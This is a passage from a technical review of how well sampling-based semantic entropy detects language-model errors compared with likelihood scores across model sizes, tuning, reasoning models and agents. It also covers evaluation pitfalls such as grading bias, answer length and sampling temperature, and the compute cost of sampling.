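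| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini: likelihood | GPT-4o-mini: semantic entropy | Edge | GPT-4o: likelihood | GPT-4o: semantic entropy | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.53 | 0.74 | +0.21 | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.66 | 0.74 | +0.08 | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| DROP | 0.63 | 0.64 | +0.01 | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.03 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
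| LiveCodeBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.85 | +0.12 |

The mathematics results appear to strongly support the hypothesis. Sampling does much better than likelihood in GPT-4o-mini but slightly worse in GPT-4o, because likelihood improves, not because semantic entropy gets worse. Averaged over the five short-answer sets, sampling's advantage falls from +0.048 in GPT-4o-mini to −0.016 in GPT-4o.

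However, BigMath accounts for about 70% of that fall, and the result there depends on length normalisation. GPT-4o-mini's sequence probability was barely better than guessing on BigMath, but its length-normalised likelihood had an AUROC of 0.79 and its average token entropy 0.85. Against the length-normalised score, the edge on BigMath hardly differs between the two models, at −0.05 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.04 for GPT-4o. Sequence probability probably did poorly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the same solution in many ways. That would also explain why the share of samples that repeated the answer word for word had an AUROC of only 0.53.

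It is also unclear how much of the difference between these models is due to size. OpenAI has not disclosed either parameter count, though GPT-4o-mini is presumably the smaller model. GPT-4o-mini answered 45% of the BigMath questions correctly and GPT-4o 40%, and the two scored about the same on OpenR1-Math. The advantage therefore fell most on questions where the presumably larger model was no more capable.

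Outside mathematics, sampling's advantage shows little sign of shrinking. On SimpleQA it stays the same, and on HotpotQA likelihood leads in both models, but by less in GPT-4o. On code, sampling leads by at least 0.10 AUROC in both models, which makes sense because programmers can write the same function in many ways. Most of sampling's small deficits in GPT-4o could be noise, since an AUROC near 0.8 on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.015.

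This study's results for semantic entropy weighted by token probabilities also look wrong. For all four models, its AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.54 on every short-answer set except SimpleQA. The discrete version reached 0.57 to 0.80 on the same questions, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had found the two versions about equally good. A fault in the implementation would explain this gap, and the weighted version is best left out of any comparison.

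### Instruction tuning narrows the samples

Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then often train the model to give answers that people prefer, for instance by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that average token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. About 70% of the total fall came from DPO.

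Liu also drew ten samples for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a tuned model. On 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on all of those questions, so its AUROC there is 0.5, while token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603. In a test with 200-token answers, all the samples fell into one group on 33.5% of questions for the tuned model and on none for the base model.

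The size of the effect depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Grouping answers that share pairs of neighbouring words gives the 40% figure, while grouping them by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) gives 79%. Neither method checks whether answers entail each other. But the direction of the effect agrees with other work. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) cites eight earlier studies and describes them as consistently finding that alignment tuning reduces the diversity of a model's output.

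Tuning can make a model's answers less diverse without harming a likelihood score. Suppose each question has two possible answers with one wording each, and a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on one question and 0.9 on another. If tuning raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales, these become 0.967 and 0.9998, so likelihood still ranks the questions in the same order. But the chance that ten samples are unanimous on both questions rises from 1% to 72%, and when they are, a score based only on those samples can't distinguish the questions. Uniform sharpening of this kind would therefore shrink the advantage of sampling-based semantic uncertainty over likelihood.

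Tuning can also make likelihood a worse measure of uncertainty, if it leads a model to add openings, caveats or explanations to only some answers. This seems to have been the larger effect in the Llama 3.1 experiments by Aichberger and colleagues. For full-sentence answers, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.034 lower in the tuned model than in the base model at 8 billion parameters, and 0.087 lower at 70 billion, while the best sampling-based score had a slightly higher AUROC after tuning.

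Tuning therefore explains only part of the published trends. In those Llama models, it raised plain semantic entropy's advantage by 0.088 and 0.097 on full sentences, several times the effect of size. In a comparison between a small base model and a large tuned one, this could easily look like a size effect. But the advantage also rose with size among the base models alone. Tuning's effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini cannot currently be measured because OpenAI has not released their base versions.

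### Why the likelihood of a reasoned answer says little

For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer $a$ given the question $x$ is an average over all the chains of thought, or traces, $r$ that the model might have written first:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid r,x)$$

One run gives $p(a\mid r,x)$, the probability of the answer given the trace, and $p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid r,x)$, the probability of the trace and answer together, but not this average.

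The probability of the answer after the trace is usually too high to be useful, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Suppose 60% of a model's traces lead to one answer and 40% to another, and each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. Every run then has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.01, which suggests near certainty, although the entropy over answers is about 0.67.

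Including the reasoning trace in a likelihood score adds thousands of tokens, which can obscure the answer's probability even more than the written explanations did in the clinical study. Testoni and Calixto avoided this by scoring only the final answers of their reasoning models, but semantic entropy still performed much better than likelihood scores.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google built to reason before answering, fit this account. It answered 54% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and all six single-pass scores that Chauhan and colleagues tested had a calibration error of 0.46. At that accuracy, a model that gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1 would have an error about this large. The single-pass scores had AUROCs of only 0.54, while semantic entropy reached 0.83. If the answers had probabilities near 1 given the question alone, the samples would almost always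 agree and semantic entropy could not work so well. The uncertainty was probably in the reasoning that came before the answer. Another possible explanation is that Google's interface returns probabilities that differ from the ones the model sampled from.

The Gemini pair also shows the opposite trend to the OpenAI pair. The next table averages the edge over the five short-answer sets. The last row compares the best sampling-based score that needs no token probabilities with the best single-pass score, both chosen separately for each model and question set.

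| Comparison | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over sequence probability | +0.048 | −0.016 | −0.012 | +0.056 |
| Semantic entropy over length-normalised likelihood | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.070 |
| Best sampling score over best single-pass score | −0.012 | −0.015 | +0.059 | +0.113 |

Google has not disclosed these models' sizes either, but if Pro is larger than Flash, the advantage grows with size in all three rows. In the OpenAI pair, the advantage clearly shrinks only in the first row, where the weak BigMath score dominates.

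Chauhan and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine the scores, which gives another measure of what samples add. The best classifier using every score beat the best one using only single-pass scores by an average AUROC of 0.029 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.030 for GPT-4o, 0.120 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.182 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gain comes from the models' judgements of their own answers, which the full set of scores also includes. But if samples had become redundant in GPT-4o, one would expect a smaller gain there than in GPT-4o-mini.

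### How many samples a reasoning model needs

A reasoning model's long trace might reduce the need for further samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that such a model can consider and reject several answers within one trace, so a single trace may already contain some of the disagreement that would otherwise appear only between samples. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities.

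They did not test likelihood. Their single-run score is *stated confidence*, a percentage that the model reports with its answer. Their sampling-based score is agreement, the share of samples that give the majority answer. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer. The AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks, were:

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
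|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

With two samples, agreement has a low AUROC partly because the samples can only agree or disagree. In the sciences other than mathematics, its AUROC of 0.666 means that the two samples agreed about 33 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. With eight samples, agreement overtook a single statement of confidence in every domain, but by only 0.017 in those sciences. Combining agreement with stated confidence was the best use of a second sample, and it beat either score alone with eight samples.

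Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort. At the same token cost, agreement was markedly weaker with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong. Ou and colleagues found that reasoning greatly improved semantic entropy. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings can be true, because at equal token cost a model with longer traces gets fewer samples.

These three models don't show a size trend. DeepSeek-R1-8B has the fewest parameters, yet in mathematics it had the highest AUROC for eight-sample agreement, 0.833, against 0.812 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.739 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The order of sizes also depends on whether you count all parameters or only those used for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters per token, so by the second count it is smaller than DeepSeek-R1-8B, which uses all of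 its parameters.

### Stated confidence overtakes semantic entropy

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested a wider range of sizes, from Qwen3-4B to GPT OSS 120B, along with three commercial models. The 798 questions came from three multiple-choice sets, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects).

Their own method, SELFDOUBT, looks for signs of doubt in the trace. It counts hedging expressions such as "perhaps" ($h$) and checking expressions such as "let me check" ($v$), and computes the ratio

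$$\text{HVR}=\frac{h}{v+1}$$

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2. SELFDOUBT puts this ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and combines them. It needs one run per question, plus 90 unlabelled traces from each model to identify the expressions that model uses.

The next table averages the AUROCs over the three question sets for the four open models. Semantic entropy used ten samples.

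| Model | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence | SELFDOUBT | Semantic entropy minus stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.774 | +0.084 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.788 | +0.023 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.841 | −0.073 |

Semantic entropy changes little and in no steady direction, while stated confidence improves with each step up in model size. Sampling's lead over stated confidence shrinks within both families, and in the largest model stated confidence does better. Across the three question sets and two families, the lead shrinks in five of six comparisons and grows by 0.006 in the other. This pattern fits the hypothesis, except that stated confidence is not a likelihood score. P(true) similarly overtook sampling on long answers in the multimodal benchmark.

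The trend is only suggestive. Each run had at most 300 questions, and multiple-choice questions leave little room for differences in wording. Sampling trails SELFDOUBT itself by 0.044, 0.035, 0.012 and then 0.076, which is not a steady increase. Pandey and colleagues didn't include a likelihood score, so their study can't show whether one would have improved along with stated confidence.

Across all seven models, SELFDOUBT had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy (0.790 against 0.741), but the two were almost identical, at 0.899, when accuracy was averaged over different shares of withheld answers. The most practical result may be a simple filter that accepts only traces with no hedging. These made up 25% of all traces, and 96% of them led to right answers, compared with roughly 80% overall.

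### Agents that use tools

An agent takes several steps, such as searches, before it answers, so each extra sample means repeating the whole series. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, tested agents that could take up to six steps. They scored the same fixed answers by the negative log-likelihood of the generated tokens and by entropies over ten sampled runs, with 1,024 questions in each setting:

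| Setting | Sequence likelihood | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Edge of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.689 | 0.701 | 0.753 | +0.064 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.790 | 0.830 | +0.033 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.692 | +0.026 |

Semantic entropy is ahead in every setting, though its lead on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, is within about one standard error if the errors are independent. On HotpotQA, predictive entropy used the same number of samples but did little or no better than likelihood, so most of the gain comes from grouping the answers by meaning. The models are too close in size to show a trend. But likelihood beat semantic entropy on short answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the kind of task again seems to matter a lot.

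Shi and colleagues also trained a small model to predict errors, mainly from the agent's internal activations. This model beat semantic entropy in all three settings, with AUROCs of 0.808, 0.903 and 0.719. It needs labelled questions and access to the activations, which text-only commercial interfaces don't provide.

### Which providers give token probabilities

For many users of commercial models, the choice between sampling and likelihood depends on what the provider returns. Chauhan and colleagues got token probabilities for the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and both Gemini models. Pandey and colleagues report that commercial reasoning interfaces don't return token probabilities for the reasoning trace. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they received only a compressed summary of the reasoning. Providers can change what they return with each new model, so users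 have to check each model's documentation.

If a provider returns only text, a likelihood score can't replace sampling, however large the model is. If it returns probabilities only for the final answer, the score can be computed but may be as uninformative as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA.

Stated confidence is available from any interface, but how well it detects errors varies widely between commercial models. In the experiments by Pandey and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.840 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.798 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.590 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten-sample semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.694, 0.735 and 0.730 for the same models. Replacing sampling with stated confidence would have improved error detection for Claude and Grok and made it much worse for Gemini.

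## How the evaluation itself can create or hide a trend

Most of the gaps measured so far between the two scores are only a few hundredths of AUROC. A gap this small can change sign when researchers grade answers differently, pick another temperature or redefine the likelihood score. Some choices raise or lower both AUROCs together, which doesn't affect the comparison. Choices that favour one score over the other are a problem, especially if they do so more at some model sizes than at others, because they can then create or hide a trend.

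### Grading errors and answer length

AUROC requires a label of right or wrong for every answer, and a program usually assigns these labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al.) derives how labelling errors affect AUROC. Let $A$ be the AUROC a score would have with perfect labels, $a$ the share of answers labelled right that are actually wrong, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually right.

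Suppose first that the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Pick one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are true, and the score ranks the pair properly with probability $A$. With probability $ab$ both labels are false, so the pair is back to front and that probability becomes $1-A$. Otherwise the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and the score can only guess. Adding these cases up gives the measured AUROC, $\hat A$:

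$$\hat A-\tfrac12=(1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random errors move every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same as long as $a+b$ is below 1. Santilli and colleagues conclude that random errors do not favour any method.

This is less reassuring for a trend across sizes, because the factor also multiplies the edge and changes with the model's accuracy. Suppose the grader gets 5% of labels wrong at random and the true edge is 0.05 at every size. For a small model that answers half the questions correctly, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05 and the measured edge is 0.045. A large model with 90% accuracy gives few wrong answers, so correct answers make up 32% of those labelled wrong. Its measured edge is 0.034, a quarter less than the small model's, although the true edge is the same.

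Grading errors that correlate with the uncertainty score can distort AUROC more than unrelated errors. If the grader's mistakes tend to favour answers with high confidence scores, the measured AUROC is too high. Answer length can cause this, because each extra token lowers the sequence likelihood and the usual form of Rouge-L also penalises extra words. An $n$-word answer that contains a one-word reference gets a Rouge-L of $2/(n+1)$. "Paris" gets 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29, below the common threshold of 0.3, so it is marked wrong.

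Consider six answers from a small model:

| Answer | Truth | Words | Rouge-L label | Negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | right | 6 | wrong | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | right | 6 | wrong | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | wrong | 1 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 6 | wrong | 1 | wrong | 1.4 | 0.69 |

With true labels, likelihood ranks four of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, while semantic entropy has an AUROC of 1. With Rouge-L labels, likelihood rises to 1 and semantic entropy falls to 0.75. Changing the labels therefore moves semantic entropy's advantage over likelihood from +0.5 to −0.25.

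Suppose a larger model gives the same six answers, but always in one word, so that the likelihood scores of answers 3 and 4 fall below those of the wrong answers. Rouge-L then grades every answer correctly, and both scores have an AUROC of 1. From the small model to the large one, the true edge shrinks from 0.5 to zero, as the hypothesis predicts, but the measured edge rises from −0.25 to zero, which looks like evidence against the hypothesis. If the larger model were the one that mixed single words with sentences, a growing edge would look like a shrinking one.

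Real distortions will be smaller, but the Llama 3.1 results lean in the expected direction. In all four models, likelihood scores did relatively better when answers were graded by word overlap than when they were graded by a model judge.

### What happened when researchers changed the grader

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders on four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA in one brief sentence. The rankings of sequence probability, length-normalised likelihood and trained classifiers changed a lot depending on the grader. The problem was clearest when answer length itself was used as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive when the grader measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model did the grading.

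Santilli and colleagues also asked people to rate 450 of the answers, with four raters for each. They recommend the model-based graders because those agreed best with the raters. All four models are about the same size, so the study shows the bias but not whether it changes with size.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much a change of grader can affect semantic entropy's advantage over perplexity, a form of length-normalised likelihood. The next table gives that advantage as the AUROC of semantic entropy minus that of perplexity. The prompts contained no worked examples, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

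| Model and questions | Edge under Rouge-L | Edge under model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | +0.069 | +0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | +0.004 | +0.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | +0.036 | +0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | −0.016 | +0.145 |
| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | +0.268 | +0.201 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | −0.117 | +0.080 |

Switching graders changes semantic uncertainty's advantage by less than 0.03 in the Llama comparisons but by almost 0.2 in one of the Mistral comparisons. If Llama and Mistral had been two sizes of one family, the choice of grader could have determined whether the advantage appeared to grow or shrink with model size.

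Length alone doesn't explain the Mistral results. The paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and answer length for that model, so the long answers that Rouge-L penalizes should have looked more certain. That should have made perplexity do worse under Rouge-L, but it did better. Some other property may affect both the grader and the score, a possibility that Santilli and colleagues raise in general terms.

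Adding five worked examples to the prompt also reduced semantic uncertainty's average advantage over likelihood under the judge. It fell by 0.046 for both models, from +0.035 to −0.011 for Llama and from +0.133 to +0.087 for Mistral. This may be because the examples made the wording of answers more uniform, which helps likelihood. A study that gave examples to its small models but not to its large chat models would create a difference larger than many of the size effects reported so far.

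Word-overlap measures can also err in the opposite direction, making likelihood look worse than it is. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) reports that standard implementations of BLEU, a word-overlap measure, return zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most references in these datasets have one or two. A correct answer of "Paris" therefore gets zero, and the answers that likelihood rates as most confident are counted as errors.

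Ielanskyi and colleagues then asked how much a researcher could gain by picking a convenient grader. When they averaged over several model judges, G-NLL was among the three best methods in 37.5% of cases, and length-normalised semantic entropy in 56.2%. When they chose the grader to favour each method in turn, the figures rose to 68.8% and 66.7%. G-NLL's gain was about three times as large, which eliminated semantic entropy's lead.

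Model judges also add noise. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Some of this noise cancels when one score's AUROC is subtracted from the other's, because both are evaluated against the same labels.

### Studies that control for length

No published study seems to compare semantic entropy with likelihood across several sizes of one model family while controlling for length. Several papers do describe methods that such a study could use.

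The simplest control for length is to compare answers only with others of similar length. *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of several models working together, sorts the answers into four groups by length, computes the AUROC in each group and averages the results. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.663 before this control and 0.560 after it. The methods ranked the same, but the paper's own method led the best rival by 0.082 instead of 0.120, so length accounted for about a third of the original lead.

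A second method builds the test set so that right and wrong answers have matching lengths. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), this brought the AUROC of length to between 0.500 and 0.530 for four models, from Phi-3-mini to Qwen2.5-14B. The models come from four families, so the study can't isolate the effect of size. *U-Space* (2026) found a similar drop for the length of reasoning traces, from 0.686 to 0.524.

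The third method subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) regresses each uncertainty score on output length and keeps only the remainder. This improved even scores that were already divided by the number of tokens, which suggests that the division doesn't remove the length bias. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, uses both matching and subtraction and keeps the lower of the two AUROCs.

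Controlling for length can also discard information that helps catch errors. With worked examples in the prompt, the length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 under the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, better than perplexity at 0.635, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Length bias is also not universal. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 among the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 among the longest, yet the uncertainty scores showed no recurring dependence on length. It is therefore sensible to report semantic uncertainty's advantage both with and without the control.

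### Which likelihood, and of which answer

The choice between raw and length-normalised likelihood reversed the apparent trend in the Llama 3.1 experiments. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that length normalisation harmed both semantic entropy and likelihood in nearly every setting. One exception was the detection of scrambled inputs. Another was the BigMath results for GPT-4o-mini, where likelihood performed well only after normalisation. Raw likelihood is therefore the better default, but it isn't safe to rely on alone.

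The comparison also depends on which answer the researchers grade. Semantic entropy has one value per question, whereas likelihood is calculated for a particular answer. Suppose every question has two possible one-word answers, and a calibrated model always gives them the same probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$. If the researchers grade the greedy answer, neither score varies between questions, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. If they grade a random sample instead, likelihood is lower when the model produces its less probable answer, but semantic entropy stays the same.

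Likelihood then has an AUROC of 0.60 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.75 when $p$ is 0.95. The edge falls from −0.10 to −0.25 as the model grows more confident, whereas with greedy answers it would have stayed at zero. Variation in wording would lower likelihood's AUROC here, so in a real experiment the edge could either rise or fall. Grading the greedy answer avoids this problem and matches the behavior of a system meant to return its most probable answer.

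### Sampling temperature and the number of samples

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much semantic entropy depends on temperature. The researchers drew five samples per question and had a language model grade a separate answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1. The best sampling temperature varied with the model and dataset. On TriviaQA, it was 0.6 for Falcon-40B and 1.0 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, while on SVAMP it was 0.3 for Falcon-40B.

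They compared several ways to choose. One takes the temperature that works best on the test questions themselves, which nobody could know in advance. Another takes the one that works best on other models and question sets, and a third picks at random. Their own method, Monte Carlo Temperature, gives each of the five samples a different temperature between 0.1 and 1. Averaging the published AUROCs over the four question sets gives very different pictures of the two Falcon models (changes computed before rounding):

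| How the temperature was chosen | Falcon-7B-Instruct | Falcon-40B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the test questions | 0.744 | 0.773 | +0.029 |
| Best on other models and questions | 0.728 | 0.714 | −0.014 |
| One value at random | 0.699 | 0.721 | +0.022 |
| A different value for each sample | 0.733 | 0.759 | +0.027 |

Semantic entropy appears to improve with size under three of the rules and get worse under the other. The study has no single-pass likelihood score, but the likelihood of a greedy answer doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, so any change in semantic entropy's performance caused by temperature would change its advantage over such a score by the same amount. The gap of 0.043 between the first two rows is about as large as the biggest change with size in the Llama 3.1 experiments. Only the smaller of the two Falcon models is instruction-tuned, so none of the four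 changes isolates the effect of size.

Tuning the temperature also gives sampling an advantage, because G-NLL has no settings to tune. Monte Carlo Temperature is one way to avoid this. Across the methods and models Cecere and colleagues tested, it fell short of the best possible temperature by 3.8% on average, compared with 5.3% for the fixed temperature chosen on other data.

The effect of drawing more samples depends on the temperature. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, using their own sampling-based score with Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. Going from 5 to 20 samples raised AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.79 at a temperature of 1, but from 0.68 to 0.76 at a temperature of 2. Researchers who draw fewer samples from their largest model to save money could therefore lower the score's AUROC on that model slightly or substantially, depending on the temperature.

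### Grouping by meaning gets harder as answers get longer

If the program that groups samples by meaning mistakenly splits ten agreeing answers into two groups of five, discrete semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, the same value as if the model had given two conflicting answers five times each. Such mistakes, like the one over the television launch date, become more likely as answers contain more details.

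When each of ten samples forms its own meaning group, discrete semantic entropy is always log 10, or 2.30, so it can't separate one such question from another. Questions also tie, at zero, when all their samples agree. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the first problem is growing because newer models write longer answers. On five question-answering sets, answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, against 2.3 for Llama-2-7B. On SQuAD, the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of meaning groups.

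Their remedy skips the grouping and uses the similarity of each pair of answers directly. For $n$ samples, a similarity measure $f$ and a scale factor $\tau$, the score is

$$\text{SNNE}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(y^i,y^j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The method counts two answers that nearly agree as closer than two that contradict each other, even if a strict grouping would separate both pairs. On the SQuAD questions, its AUROC was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and the advantage was largest where the samples fell into many groups.

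That result shows room for improvement in semantic entropy, but the correlation with length may arise because the grouping fails on longer answers or because the model writes more when it is unsure. In the second case, the extra groups reflect real disagreement. The experiments also don't include a greedy likelihood score, and longer answers harm likelihood scores too. Nguyen and colleagues report a length difference between generations of models, not sizes, so it is mainly a reason not to compare an old small model with a new large one.

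Studies use different grouping programs. Some use a small entailment classifier, while Cecere and colleagues used Amazon's Nova Micro language model. Using one program for all model sizes is necessary but may not be enough, because its error rate can change with the style of the answers. Someone also has to check its groups by hand at each size.

### A fair test

The Llama 3.1 experiments come closest to testing this question, but they cover only two model sizes. A better test would use at least five sizes from one family, including some below 3 billion parameters, where sampling should help most if the hypothesis is right. Base and instruction-tuned models should form separate series. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend separating them, because every method they tried did poorly on base models. All models should answer the same questions with the same prompt, giving short answers in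 one set of runs and full sentences in another.

Each model would give one greedy answer to each question. The researchers would grade that answer and compute G-NLL from it, with the length-normalised version as a second baseline. For semantic entropy, ten samples per question at a temperature fixed in advance would be enough, as long as the number of samples and the temperature stay the same at every model size. Any change to the question between samples, like the reshuffled options in the clinical study, would have to apply to both semantic entropy and the likelihood scores, or to neither.

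Several model judges should grade the answers, and people should check a random sample at every model size, spread evenly over short and long answers. Besides confirming that the judges are good on average, this check gives estimates of $a$ and $b$ for each model, which show how much of a shrinking advantage comes from mislabelled answers. It also shows whether the mistakes depend on answer length.

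The uncertainty of the result should come from resampling whole questions. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with repeats allowed, and compute both AUROCs for every model on that same draw. Subtract to get each model's edge, then fit a line through the edges:

$$\text{Edge}(m)=\alpha+\beta\log N_m$$

where $N_m$ is the number of parameters of model $m$. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values of $\beta$ form a confidence interval for the trend. Because both scores and all sizes share the same questions in each draw, much of the noise from unusually hard or easy questions cancels.

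If the hypothesis is right, the edge should be clearly above zero in the smallest models, and the interval for $\beta$ should be entirely below zero. The researchers should also publish the two AUROCs behind each edge to show which score changed. Repeating the analysis within groups of similar answer length would show whether the trend depends on larger models writing longer or shorter answers.

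## What the evidence implies for compute cost

Nobody has yet run a full test across model sizes, but anyone who deploys a language model still has to decide whether to sample. That decision depends on compute as well as AUROC. Ten samples from a large model take far more compute than ten from a small one, even if the improvement in error detection is the same.

### What ten samples cost

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates. A 20-token answer therefore takes about 2.8 trillion operations with 70 billion parameters and 0.32 trillion with 8 billion. Ten extra samples multiply the computation needed for generation by eleven at either size. They add 28 trillion operations for the large model and 3.2 trillion for the small one, about as many as the large model uses for a single answer.

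These figures leave out the prompt. Processing a 300-token prompt takes the 70-billion-parameter model 42 trillion operations. A server can store the results and reuse them for every sample. Generating eleven answers instead of one then raises the total from 44.8 trillion to 72.8 trillion operations, a factor of 1.6 instead of eleven. If the user sends eleven separate requests and the provider stores nothing, the factor is eleven again.

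Running time also isn't proportional to the number of operations. To generate one token, a server reads all of the model's weights from memory, about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. Eleven answers generated in parallel share each read, so a server with spare capacity can produce them in little more time than one. On a busy server, the extra samples use capacity that would otherwise serve other users' requests. The user waits for the longest sample to finish, then for the samples to be grouped by meaning.

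Grouping the samples can take more computation than generating them when the model is small. Ten samples form 45 pairs, and the entailment classifier may have to run on each pair in both directions, for up to 90 runs. Suppose the classifier has 0.4 billion parameters and each run covers 80 tokens, enough for two copies of the question, each with one answer. Grouping then takes at most 5.8 trillion operations, which is about a fifth of the computation needed to generate the samples with a 70-billion-parameter model but nearly twice that needed with an 8-billion-parameter model. If all the samples agree, each has to be compared only with the first, and the total falls to 1.2 trillion.

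### When the errors caught are worth the compute

Suppose people review a fixed share of the answers, always those with the highest uncertainty scores. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $\Delta R$ the increase in the share of errors that reviewers catch when sampling replaces likelihood, $V$ the value of catching one error, and $C$ the cost of sampling and grouping per question. Sampling pays if

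$$e\,\Delta R\,V>C$$

To get $\Delta R$ from AUROC, we need an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Take 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and enough reviewers to check 200. If likelihood has an AUROC of 0.75, edges of 0.02 and 0.10 give sampling AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.85 (differences computed before rounding):

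| AUROC | Errors caught in 200 reviews | Extra errors caught | Extra reviews needed to match this with likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89 | – | – |
| 0.77 | 94 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.85 | 117 | 27 | 99 |

The last column lets readers apply the rule without putting a value on an error. An edge of 0.02 is worth the cost of 16 more reviews per 1,000 answers, and an edge of 0.10 is worth the cost of 99.

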